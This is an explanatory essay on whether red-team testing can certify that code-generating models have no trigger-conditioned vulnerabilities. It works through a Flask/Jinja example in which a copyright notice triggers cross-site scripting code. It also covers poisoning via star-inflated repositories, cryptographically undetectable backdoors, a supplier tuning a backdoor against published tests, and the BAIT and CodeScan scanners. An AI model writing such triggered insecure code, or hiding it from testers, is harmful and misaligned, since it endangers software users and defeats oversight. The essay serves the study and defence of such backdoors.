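# Can Red-Team Testing Certify That a Code-Generating Model Has No Hidden, Conditional Vulnerabilities?

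## What a conditional vulnerability is and what a certificate could claim

A conditional vulnerability is a security flaw that a code-generating language model writes into software only, or far more often, when its input meets some condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a phrase in a comment, a date, a company's name, a kind of project, or a sign that the model is working for a real customer rather than a tester. Without the trigger, the model writes code as secure as its competitors' code, so a buyer who tries it on everyday tasks notices nothing. Red-team testing means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave before others rely on it. Whether it could support a certificate that a model has no conditional vulnerabilities depends a good deal on what the certificate is supposed to mean.

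Developers train code-generating models on large bodies of source code, most of it from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. Given the text of a file so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and builds its suggestion token by token. Programmers use these models through code assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports that up to 90% of developers used such tools in 2025. A flaw that one popular model produces regularly can therefore end up in many programs.

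### Weaknesses and the CWE catalogue

Security engineers classify flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed catalogue published by the non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that can, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. Each type of weakness has a number. CWE-798, for instance, is the use of passwords or keys written directly into the source code. A particular flaw in a particular product, once public, receives an identifier from a separate list, the CVE, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. The CWE is more useful for testing code models, because a model keeps producing new programs and testers can only check them for known types of mistake.

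Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) ranked first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it had the year before. It arises when a program puts user-controlled text into a web page without neutralising the characters that have a special meaning there. An attacker can then enter a script instead of, say, a name, and the browser of anyone who opens the page runs the script as if it came from the site. According to MITRE's *CWE-79*, attackers most often use the weakness to steal private information in a visitor's cookies, such as the data that keep the visitor logged in. The damage is greatest when the visitor is an administrator.

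### A Flask application with and without the trigger

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, illustrate the problem with Flask, a framework for writing web applications in Python. Flask relies on a template engine, Jinja, to fill the blanks in a page. Suppose that a template file, `hello.html`, contains the line `<p>Hello, {{ name }}</p>`, and that a programmer wants a page that greets visitors by the name given in the web address. The model normally completes the function like this:

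```python
@app.route("/hello")
def hello():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
    return render_template("hello.html", name=name)
```

Now suppose that the model has a conditional vulnerability, and that its trigger is the copyright notice of one particular company at the top of the file. In that company's files the model writes:

```python
@app.route("/hello")
def hello():
    name = request.args.get("name", "")
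    with open("templates/hello.html") as f:
        return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name=name)
```

Both versions run, and both return a page that reads "Hello, Ana" for a visitor called Ana. They behave differently when the name contains HTML. Flask's documentation page *Templates* explains that `render_template` escapes the contents of `.html` templates by default, replacing characters such as `<` and `&` with codes that the browser displays but does not act on. If someone puts a script in the web address in place of a name, the visitor sees the script as text and the browser does not run it. The raw Jinja class does not escape by default. Jinja's *API* gives the default setting as `autoescape=False`, so the script goes into the page intact and the browser runs it. An attacker only has to persuade a logged-in user to click a link that contains the script.

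Flask supplies its templates with helper functions that the raw class lacks, so a template that calls one of them would fail with an error under the second version. In a simple page like this one, though, both versions pass a functional test with ordinary names.

The second version doesn't look suspicious either. Jinja's documentation describes creating a template directly as "not usually recommended", but it is a documented feature that programmers do use. In a GitHub discussion, a user pointed out that the first example in Jinja's own introduction was open to trivial cross-site scripting. The reply was that changing the default would break everybody's code. Automatic checkers can detect the problem in its plain form. CodeQL, a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it), has a rule called *Jinja2 templating with autoescape=False* that flags Jinja environments with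 escaping switched off. An attacker who knows the rule can have the model write the same flaw in a less recognisable form.

The attack target is the insecure code that someone has trained a model to produce. The raw Jinja call is one of many possible targets, and *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) lists two others that are similarly inconspicuous. One is the argument `verify=False` in a web request, which turns off the check that the program is talking to the right server. The other is the network address `0.0.0.0`, which opens an internal service to every network the machine is connected to.

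### Three origins

A model can acquire a conditional vulnerability through data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in its training data to teach it a behaviour the attacker wants. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) worked out the method for code completion in *You Autocomplete Me*. In the Flask case, the attacker would collect ordinary Flask files and make two sets of altered copies. Each file in the first set carries the company's copyright notice and renders its page through raw Jinja, while each file in the second lacks the notice and calls `render_template`. A model that trains on both sets learns to connect the insecure call with the notice. The attacker doesn't touch the model or anything the victim types, but does have to get the files into the training data, for instance through public repositories with inflated popularity ratings. The number of planted files can be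 small. Schuster and colleagues found that 600 GitHub stars were enough to place a repository among the 5,000 top-rated in Python, and that several online services sold stars.

The trigger can vary from file to file. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) classifies the triggers known from research on code models by their design. A fixed trigger is always the same piece of dead code (code that never affects the result) or the same variable name. For a grammatical trigger, the attacker generates dead code at random from a set of rules, so it differs between files. An adaptive trigger depends on the code around it and blends in even better. None of these triggers changes what the program does, so test cases do not expose them.

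Someone who controls the model can also train the behaviour in directly, which Schuster and colleagues call model poisoning. The attacker fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small set of chosen examples) and passes on the altered weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model does. The attacker may be the developer, a contractor hired to train the model, or an intruder on the server where the weights are stored. Schuster and colleagues point out that software companies usually review every line of production code and trace it to a named programmer, but keep no comparable history of changes to weights. This is a problem for a certifier because the party that supplies the model and its paperwork may have planted the flaw.

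A conditional behaviour that someone deliberately put into a model, by either route, is a backdoor. Conditional vulnerabilities can also arise without an attacker, as side effects of training. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned topics irrelevant to the programming task, such as Tibet or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this. It conjectures that training for political conformity taught the model to associate those words with something bad, and that this association affected its code, but it says it lacks the information to confirm this. If a vulnerability arises this way, the training data contains no planted examples for an inspector to find, and a scanner has no single attack target to recover.

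Terms vary in this literature. Yan and colleagues call an attack a backdoor attack only if the model needs a separate trigger, and a poisoning attack if the model writes the insecure code for any suitable task. A model poisoned in this narrower sense would use raw Jinja for every Flask page, so a tester who asked for a few Flask pages would see the insecure code. A model that also needs a trigger is hard to test because ordinary requests for Flask pages may not include it.

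### Clever prompts and ordinary mistakes

People can also get insecure code out of a sound model with a manipulative prompt, such as a story about a security class that needs a flawed program to study. The attacker writes that prompt, whereas with a conditional vulnerability an innocent programmer writes the prompt, months after someone else planted the behaviour. Schuster and colleagues make this distinction by assuming an attacker who cannot alter the model's input and has to choose conditions that will occur in the victim's files anyway. The distinction is less sharp in practice, since an attacker who has planted a trigger phrase may also be able to slip it into a shared project. A test for resistance to manipulative prompts still reveals little about hidden triggers, because it varies the requests a hostile user might make, while the trigger may be in a harmless line at the top of a file.

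Ordinary mistakes are harder to separate from conditional vulnerabilities, because the code can be identical. Models learn from code in which programmers use raw Jinja without escaping, so a model with nothing hidden in it will sometimes do the same. In CrowdStrike's tests without trigger words, DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. One insecure Flask page is therefore no evidence of a trigger. A model has a conditional vulnerability if, on the same task, its code is much more likely to contain the flaw when the trigger is present (probability *p*₁) than when it is absent (probability *p*₀). To measure either probability, testers need a judge (a person, a static analyser or another language model) to decide whether each piece of code is vulnerable, and the judge's errors affect both measurements.

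Schuster and colleagues tried to make a model suggest ECB, an encryption setting that encrypts each block of a message separately, so that identical blocks stay recognisable. After an attack aimed at a single repository, a model based on GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) gave ECB as its top suggestion with a probability of 73% in that repository, up from zero, but almost never did so in others.

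### What the tester can see

Testers with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Most customers have this kind of access, because they use the model over the internet while it runs on the developer's servers. Testers with white-box access can also read the model's weights and its internal activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. A test may not use all the access that the tester has. For example, CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights to avoid any filters that DeepSeek's online service might add, but it drew its conclusions from the text that the model produced.

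A tester may have a model's weights without its training data. The spectral signature method, which Le and colleagues study, needs both. It runs every training example through a model, records the internal representation of each, and flags as suspect the examples that deviate most from the average along the main directions of variation.

### Three claims of falling strength

A certificate for the Flask case could make any of the following claims, from the strongest to the weakest.

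- **Absence claim:** no input exists that makes this model write cross-site scripting flaws more often than it ordinarily does.
- **Rate claim:** on page-rendering tasks drawn at random from a stated set, the model writes such a flaw in fewer than 1% of cases, with 95% confidence.
- **Search claim:** testers with black-box access made a stated number of queries, by a stated method, in search of a trigger of a stated kind, and found none.

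The absence claim covers every possible input, including files that nobody has written yet, so a single counterexample refutes it. The claim rules out only conditional vulnerabilities. A model with no trigger could still write raw Jinja calls at a steady, high rate, and the claim would remain true.

The rate claim has an exact statistical meaning. If testers draw 299 tasks independently from the set and find no flaw, they can state with 95% confidence that the rate on that set is below 1%, because a model with a rate of 1% or more would come through 299 tasks clean less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). Everything then depends on the set. Let ε, the test trigger rate, be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. The rate that the test measures is

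*r* = ε*p*₁ + (1 − ε)*p*₀.

With the 73% that Schuster and colleagues measured, a *p*₀ of about zero and a trigger in one test file out of a thousand, *r* is about 0.073%, and the model would very probably pass. The rate that matters to a user comes from the same formula, with ε replaced by the use trigger rate δ, which is the share of inputs in real use that contain the trigger. If a model has a targeted backdoor, δ is zero for most users but close to one for programmers working in the targeted repository. About 73% of the top suggestions these programmers get for the encryption mode would be insecure, and the certificate would not protect them even though it was accurate.

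The search claim describes what the testers did, so it can be true even if the model has a backdoor. Its value depends on how often the same search finds a backdoor when one exists. Testers can measure this by running the search on seeded models, in which colleagues have planted a known backdoor, and on clean ones. The detection rate is the share of compromised models that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. The claim also covers only the kind of trigger or flaw it states. CodeScan, the scanner that Yan and colleagues built, requires its user to name the classes of vulnerability in advance and supply suitable prompts for each, and they do not offer it as a way to discover uncommon or unknown ones. A model that passed a scan for cross-site scripting might still write `verify=False` whenever the copyright notice appeared.

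The main views on red-team testing differ over which of these claims a certifier may make. Some people think testing can never prove a trigger absent. They reject the absence claim but accept the rate and search claims, as long as nobody extends them to inputs outside the tests. Others think testers can find planted backdoors in practice. They rely on the search claim and take it as good evidence of absence once the method has worked on seeded models. A third group thinks assurance must come from the weights and the training data. They accept the rate and search claims as records of testing, but would make a claim close to absence only with evidence of how the developer made the model and what its weights contain.

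## The view that testing can never prove a trigger absent

The case against the absence claim starts with counting. Suppose that testers draw *m* coding tasks independently from a fixed set, that a share ε of the tasks in the set contains the trigger, and that the model writes the flaw every time it meets the trigger and never otherwise. A single task lacks the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so the whole test misses it with probability

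(1 − ε)ᵐ.

This probability shrinks as the testers add tasks, but it never reaches zero. The testers choose *m*, but they do not know ε because it depends on a trigger that someone else chose.

### Sample sizes and the rule of three

The reasoning behind the rate claim with 299 tasks works for any number of tests. After *m* tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that 95% confidence still allows satisfies (1 − *p*)ᵐ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *m* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

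*p* ≈ 3/*m*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley. The paper, written for surgeons, warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff apply the same rule, under regulatory requirements, to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

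If the trigger occurs in one task out of a thousand, testers need 2,995 tasks for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. If they run 30,000 tasks and find no flaws, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/30,000, or 100 per million. An assistant that answers ten million requests a day could still write nearly 1,000 flawed pieces of code daily at a rate below that limit.

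| Share of test tasks with the trigger | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of meeting it | Tasks needed for a 99% chance | Chance that 30,000 tasks all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 5% |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 97% |

The bound applies to the test set as a whole. Drug-safety staff can also use the rule for a subgroup, such as one age group, but then they must divide by the number of patients in that subgroup. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 coding tasks asked for a Flask page. The testers can claim only that the rate for Flask pages is below 1%. If none of the files carried a certain company's copyright notice, the testers can claim nothing about files that do.

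An attacker can push ε far below anything in the table. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000⁵ such sequences, or about 3.1 × 10²³. A test file of 1,000 random tokens contains 996 runs of five, so the probability that it includes the trigger is about 3.2 × 10⁻²¹. By the rule of three, testers would need roughly 9.4 × 10²⁰ files for a 95% chance of hitting it. At a million files per second, that would take about 30 million years. The 30,000 clean tests exclude only failure rates above 10⁻⁴, which is about 3 × 10¹⁶ times the rate at which this trigger would appear.

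Real files don't consist of random tokens. If the five tokens form an ordinary phrase, ordinary tests will include it much sooner. If they form nonsense, realistic test files will practically never contain them, so testers need a method that guides them towards likely triggers.

Even for common triggers, these sample sizes are best-case figures, because the model may not write the flaw every time the trigger appears. If it does so 73% of the time, as in Schuster and colleagues' repository attack, and ε is 0.001, a test exposes the flaw with a probability of 0.00073, and testers need about 4,100 tasks. If the judge also overlooks half of the flawed code, they need about 8,200. Running the same task ten times does not replace ten different tasks, because either all ten runs contain the trigger or none does. For medical studies that found no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly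 advises reviewers to ask how thorough the methods of detection were, as well as how many patients the researchers followed and for how long.

Ordinary mistakes are a bigger problem. The rule of three applies only when testing finds no flaws, which is rare for code-generating models. At the 19% flaw rate that CrowdStrike measured for DeepSeek-R1 without trigger words, testers would expect about 570 flawed programs in 3,000 tasks, give or take about 21 by chance. About three of those tasks would contain the trigger. Even if the model failed on all three, the trigger would add only two or three flawed programs to the 570. Testers would not see this increase by counting flaws, so they would have to notice what those few programs had in common.

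A 95% bound also doesn't show how likely the model is to have a backdoor. That depends on what the testers knew beforehand, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that statisticians should include such knowledge explicitly in the calculation. It also argues that cautious upper bounds can backfire when someone uses them in later predictions or decisions. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier has planted a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one task in a thousand, 3,000 clean tests reduce that chance to about 0.5%. If the trigger is the random five-token sequence, the same tests leave it at 10%. A supplier who wants to deceive the certifier will choose the rare trigger, so sampling is least useful against the backdoors that most need to be ruled out.

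### Triggers that are rarer in tests than in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turned this argument into lower bounds on how wrong any tester must be. The work is a preprint from February 2026 by a single author at Johns Hopkins University. Srivastava considers black-box testers who want to estimate the harm a model will do in use. The model in question behaves exactly like a safe one except on inputs that contain the trigger. The bounds use the following quantities:

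- *m* is the number of tests.
- ε is the test trigger rate and δ the use trigger rate. (Strictly, ε is an upper limit on the first and δ a lower limit on the second.)
- *L* is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, where the loss on each input lies between 0 and 1.

If the loss is 1 for code that contains the flaw and 0 otherwise, then *L* is *p*₁ − *p*₀, the change the trigger causes in the probability of insecure code.

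A passive tester draws inputs independently from a fixed distribution and does not adjust them along the way. Srivastava's Theorem 4.1 concerns such a tester facing one of two models, one safe and one with a trigger. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the loss in use, the average error on at least one of the two models is no smaller than

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares what the tester would see in each case. With a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, no test contains the trigger, and both models give the same answers. The tester must then give the same estimate for both, although their true losses in use are at least δ*L* apart. The best single estimate is halfway between the two losses, so it is off by at least δ*L*/2 in each case. The bound has a quarter instead of a half only because the proof method is slightly loose.

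In the repository attack, δ is 1 and *L* is about 0.73 for programmers in the targeted repository. If one test in a thousand contains the trigger, a tester who runs 100 tests must expect an error of at least 17 percentage points on one of the two models. After 3,000 tests, the bound falls below one point. If the trigger never occurs in the test distribution, ε is zero and the bound stays at 18 points regardless of the number of tests.

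Srivastava also works out sample sizes in Theorem 6.1. A passive tester needs 1/ε tests on average to find the first trigger. For ε = 0.001, the tester needs 2,996 tests to find one with 95% probability. (The exact figure is 2,995, but Srivastava uses an approximation.) The average wait in this case is 1,000 tests, but there is still a 37% chance that the first 1,000 contain no trigger.

Red teams usually work differently. They look at the model's answers and choose the next input accordingly, which makes them adaptive testers. For these Srivastava considers a trigger spread at random over all possible inputs, so that each input sets off the behaviour with probability ε. Skill doesn't help against such a trigger. Whatever input the tester picks next, its chance of setting off the behaviour is still ε, because past failures to find the trigger contain no hint of where it is. The chance of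 finding it in *m* queries is therefore at most *m*ε. By Theorem 5.1, the tester's average error in the worst case is at least

(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

This bound contains ε where the passive bound had δ, which makes it much weaker. With *L* = 0.73, ε = 0.001 and 100 queries, it is about 0.016 percentage points, roughly a thousandth of the passive bound. It is small because the harm is small. Srivastava shows that a trigger spread at random is, on average, exactly as rare in use as in tests. Users of such a model would hardly ever encounter the trigger, and a certificate that claimed only a rate would describe their risk about correctly.

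δ can be much larger than ε despite a skilled adaptive tester only if someone holds a key, meaning that they know which inputs contain the trigger and make sure those inputs turn up in use. In the Flask case, the key is just knowing that one company's files carry a certain notice, and a tester who thought of company names could find it. Srivastava's examples need no attacker. In one, a self-driving car's makers rarely tested it in snow, and a customer then drives it every day in a snowy region. A passive tester with the wrong test set will miss conditions like these, but an adaptive tester who thinks of snow can test in it. CrowdStrike found the effect of political words on DeepSeek-R1 in much the same way, by adding topics that a normal coding test would leave out. The adaptive bound applies only to triggers that leave the tester with nothing to guess from.

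### Triggers that only a key-holder can produce

Cryptographers have shown that an attacker can have a key no tester could guess. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm dishonestly keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by very slightly changing a few details of the application. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as promised.

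They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. Efficient here means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition therefore covers every test a red team could feasibly run, including tests nobody has invented yet.

Their first theorem, which concerns black-box testers, assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that anyone can compute but nobody can feasibly invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, although no one has proved it. If it holds, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient black-box tester can detect. Without the key, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. That remains true if the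 tester can read the weights, though the tester may then notice that the model contains a backdoor. Observers who have seen many inputs altered to trigger the backdoor still can't produce a new one.

The second theorem covers white-box testers but applies to far fewer models. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer trained by a method called Random Fourier Features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the output layer learns from data. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that designers of quantum-resistant encryption also make. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even given all the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the agreed procedure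 on the agreed data. A similar result holds for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that further training by a buyer can fail to remove a hidden backdoor. For any neural network, there is another of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives the same outputs and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. They leave open whether the white-box backdoors survive further training.

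Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the white-box result to deeper networks. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, they prove that a trainer can plant a backdoor that a detector would have only a slight chance of recognising, even with the weights and unlimited computing power. The proof applies to networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Language models that write code do not have this structure. The backdoor also differs from a conditional vulnerability because it lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output.

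Bogdanov and colleagues also criticize the earlier white-box theorem. They point out that in one of its two constructions, an outsider without the key can find manipulated inputs at least as strong as the key-holder's, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no real advantage. Other researchers have extended white-box undetectability to some language models using program obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

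In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) report cryptographic backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind current code-generating models. They report that testers cannot set off these backdoors even with full access to the weights, but concede that the backdoors are "not completely undetectable in white-box settings".

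Srivastava's Theorem 7.3 applies the cryptography to the gap between tests and use. It relies on trapdoor one-way functions, which are infeasible to invert without a secret, the trapdoor. If such functions exist, there are models, test distributions and use distributions for which every input in use contains the trigger, so δ is 1, the largest possible value. Yet no efficient black-box tester without the trapdoor can distinguish the unsafe model from a safe one noticeably better than by guessing at random.

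The theorem has a condition on which Srivastava insists. The tester must have no way of computing the trigger function in the forward direction, the direction that is easy. A tester who could compute it would simply choose a value, work out the matching input, and see the unsafe behaviour at the first attempt. The condition is plausible for a model behind an online service. It is less so for a model with published weights, because the function is then somewhere in the weights and a tester may be able to isolate it. The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues is sturdier here, since it does not depend on keeping the check secret. (Srivastava describes their backdoors as based on pseudorandom functions, but they use digital signatures for the black-box result.)

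With a code assistant, the obvious candidate for putting the trigger into every input is whoever writes the software that assembles the prompt from the programmer's files and instructions. If the company that runs the model also writes that software, it hardly needs a backdoor, because it could swap the model after certification or alter the code before it reaches the programmer. Theorem 7.3 is more relevant to a buyer who runs the certified weights on its own machines and gets the surrounding software from someone else.

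### Worst cases and the backdoors people plant

The main objection to these arguments is that worst-case theorems do not describe the backdoors that people actually plant. Srivastava acknowledges this limitation, saying that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions of this kind. Practical detection methods exploit regularities, such as a model's internal activations on trigger inputs forming a separate cluster. Srivastava's worst-case triggers were chosen to lack such regularities.

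The reply is strongest for data poisoning. A poisoner who uploads files to public repositories does not set the weights and has no influence over the random numbers used in training. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training, and they write that backdoors from data poisoning are probably detectable. They cite the success of the spectral signature method, but that method needs the training data, so its success does not show that a black-box red team would find the same backdoor.

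Poisoners also have to choose triggers that will occur in their victims' files. A random five-token sequence would be very hard for testers to find, but no programmer would type it, so the attacker would need another way to insert it into the files. A copyright notice or the name of a library already appears in ordinary files, so a tester has some chance of thinking of it. The bounds also require a poisoned model to match a clean one exactly on every other input, which need not be true in practice. Poisoned examples may change the model's behaviour on neighbouring tasks, and testers can look for such traces. Srivastava allows for some of this leakage in an extension of the theorems, but a certifier would have to measure how much occurs in real models.

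The reply does not affect the sampling arithmetic, which requires only that the trigger condition be rare in the tests. The arithmetic does not depend on cryptography or a worst-case attacker. It applies to a trigger that arose by accident, and to a careless poisoner's trigger that any competent red team could have guessed but did not.

The reply that the worst case is unusual also fails to support a claim that no trigger exists, because that claim covers every input, including the worst case. If one-way functions exist, black-box testing cannot support such a claim for classifiers from a supplier the certifier doesn't trust. The theorem does not strictly apply to code-generating models, but it would be odd if a larger and more flexible kind of model were easier to certify, and the work on transformers gives no reason to expect this.

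Certification is difficult partly because the certifier has to decide before the model goes into use. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an easier task, in which a defender with the full description of a model receives one input and has to say whether it sets off a backdoor. They chose this task because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that flagging a model without being given such an input can be impossible. In their version, the attacker needs a method that works for a randomly drawn trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power then succeeds almost always, provided that the backdoor changes the model's behaviour on a small enough share of inputs. The more complex the possible models, the smaller this share has to be.

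With realistic computing power, the results are mixed. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, and they give a very fast one for decision trees of moderate size when all inputs are equally likely. For general programs of moderate size, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists. Their positive results support monitoring a model during use but are of little help in certifying it beforehand.

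The weight of this reply therefore depends on whom the certifier suspects. The undetectable backdoors described in the theorems are a remote possibility if the suspect is a stranger who planted files in a public repository, but a supplier does control training, as the theorems assume of the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues say that earlier research on backdoors risks becoming a cat-and-mouse game, in which competing groups keep announcing better ways to hide and detect them. A dishonest supplier has the advantage of moving last in such a game, because it can run the certifier's published tests on its own model and keep changing the backdoor until the tests no longer detect it.

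## The view that planted backdoors can be found by scanning

The sampling arithmetic applies to testers who wait for the trigger to turn up in their tasks. Some researchers think testers can ignore the trigger and look for the attack target instead. Training a model to write a particular piece of insecure code changes how it behaves even when the trigger is absent, and a scanner is a program that looks for these changes automatically. If scanning works, a rare trigger such as a random sequence of five tokens protects the attacker no better than a common company name, because the tester doesn't need to find the trigger.

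### BAIT and the first token of the attack target

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a language model learns to predict each token of an answer from everything before it, including the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose an attacker trains a chatbot to reply "Click", then a malicious link, then "for more information" whenever a trigger appears. The model learns that the trigger leads to "Click", but it also learns that "Click" leads to the link, and this second association works without the trigger. A tester can therefore ask for a simple recipe and make the model begin its answer with "Click". A backdoored model then tends to produce the attacker's sentence instead of writing about food, as a clean model would.

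Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on this effect. Let α be the average probability that the trained model reproduces the whole target when the trigger is present, and let *n* be the number of tokens in the target. If a tester supplies the first *t* − 1 tokens of the target after an arbitrary prompt, the model produces the next one with an expected probability of at least about

α^((*t* + 1)/*n*).

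The full bound also allows for ordinary answers that happen to continue the same way, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens this hardly changes the result. For α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, the bound never falls below 0.78. It is this high because the target appears only in poisoned examples, so its opening strongly predicts the rest. The proof assumes that the target occurs nowhere else in the training data and that the model learns all the target's tokens about equally well. If these assumptions fail, the true probability can fall below the bound.

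BAIT scans a model by appending the first token of the vocabulary to each of 20 harmless prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds the most likely token to each, and repeats the process until the sequence is up to 20 tokens long. If the probabilities are spread too widely, it moves on to the next token of the vocabulary. When the choice is unclear, it also checks which token would most likely follow each candidate. One backdoored model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". A finished sequence's Q-score is the average probability along it. BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

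The evaluation covered 153 language models and six types of attack. BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and five methods that search for the trigger and the target together averaged 0.61. For models with seven to eight billion parameters, a scan took about five minutes with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes with one of 256,000.

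BAIT needs the probabilities of the output tokens, which some services withhold, but not the model's weights. OpenAI's service provided the 20 highest probabilities per step, which were enough to flag three backdoored OpenAI models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a related pattern they call sequence lock, in which a backdoored model generates its target with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

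### Many spellings and harmless repetition

These results concern targets that are fixed or nearly fixed sentences, but insecure code can take many forms. With the raw Jinja flaw, a poisoned model may write `with open("order.html") as f:` after one prompt and `with open("index.html") as f:` after another. The flaw is the same, but the file names differ, so the average probability drops at that point and BAIT may abandon the sequence.

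Harmless code can cause the opposite error because much of it is repetitive. After the token `month`, a clean model may list January, February and March whatever the prompt, and the list gets a high Q-score. The proof also assumes that the backdoor's output is rare in ordinary training data. This is true of "We have kidnapped you", but programmers often write raw Jinja calls and `verify=False`.

Yan and colleagues compared BAIT with CodeScan, the scanner they developed for code models. CodeScan recovered the insecure code from 82 of 84 attacked models. BAIT recovered it from only 36, even though they gave it the correct first token of the target code, which a real tester would not know.

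### How CodeScan scans a model

CodeScan also supplies the first token, but then compares the structure of the code that follows. The tester names a weakness and provides 20 clean prompts for tasks in which it could arise. For cross-site scripting, each prompt is a Flask file that stops just before the code that renders the page.

1. CodeScan appends one vocabulary token to all 20 prompts and lets the model write up to 60 tokens after each.
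2. It removes comments and empty lines and turns each remaining line into a syntax tree, which represents the line's grammatical structure. It ignores variable names and literal values, so the two `open` lines above become identical.
3. It goes through the outputs line by line, groups those with the same structure and follows the groups that recur.
4. It rebuilds one representative snippet from each surviving group by majority vote on every function call and argument. Without this step, `requests.get(url)` and `requests.get(url, verify=False)` could end up in the same group and the crucial argument could get lost.
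5. It asks a language model, GPT-5 mini, whether the snippet contains the named weakness. If the answer is yes, CodeScan flags the model and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next token.

In the third step, CodeScan follows a single group if it has more than five members and at least twice as many as the next largest. If 14 of the 20 outputs share one structure and 4 share another, it follows the 14. When no group leads so clearly, it calculates the entropy of the group sizes,

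*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of outputs in group *i*. The entropy is highest, at log₂ *K*, when all *K* groups are equally large. Groups of 8, 7 and 5 reach 98% of the maximum. This is above the limit of 85%, so CodeScan stops following the outputs and keeps the code up to that line as a candidate. Groups of 10, 8, 1 and 1 reach only 73%, and CodeScan follows the two largest.

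The steps before the last one do not separate insecure code from harmless code. The list of months recurs as reliably as a planted Jinja call, and only the judge in the last step can discard the list.

CodeScan uses only the text of the model's outputs. It doesn't need the model's own vocabulary, since it still found the backdoors in three test models when it took its starting tokens from other model families. But the tester must be able to write the beginning of the model's output, which code completion allows by design and a chat service may not.

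### Results on 117 models

The main experiment used 111 models, 84 attacked and 27 clean, with about seven billion parameters each. They were built on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. Six larger attacked models, with up to 34 billion parameters, brought the total to 117. The attack targets were raw Jinja rendering, disabled certificate checks and network services open to every address.

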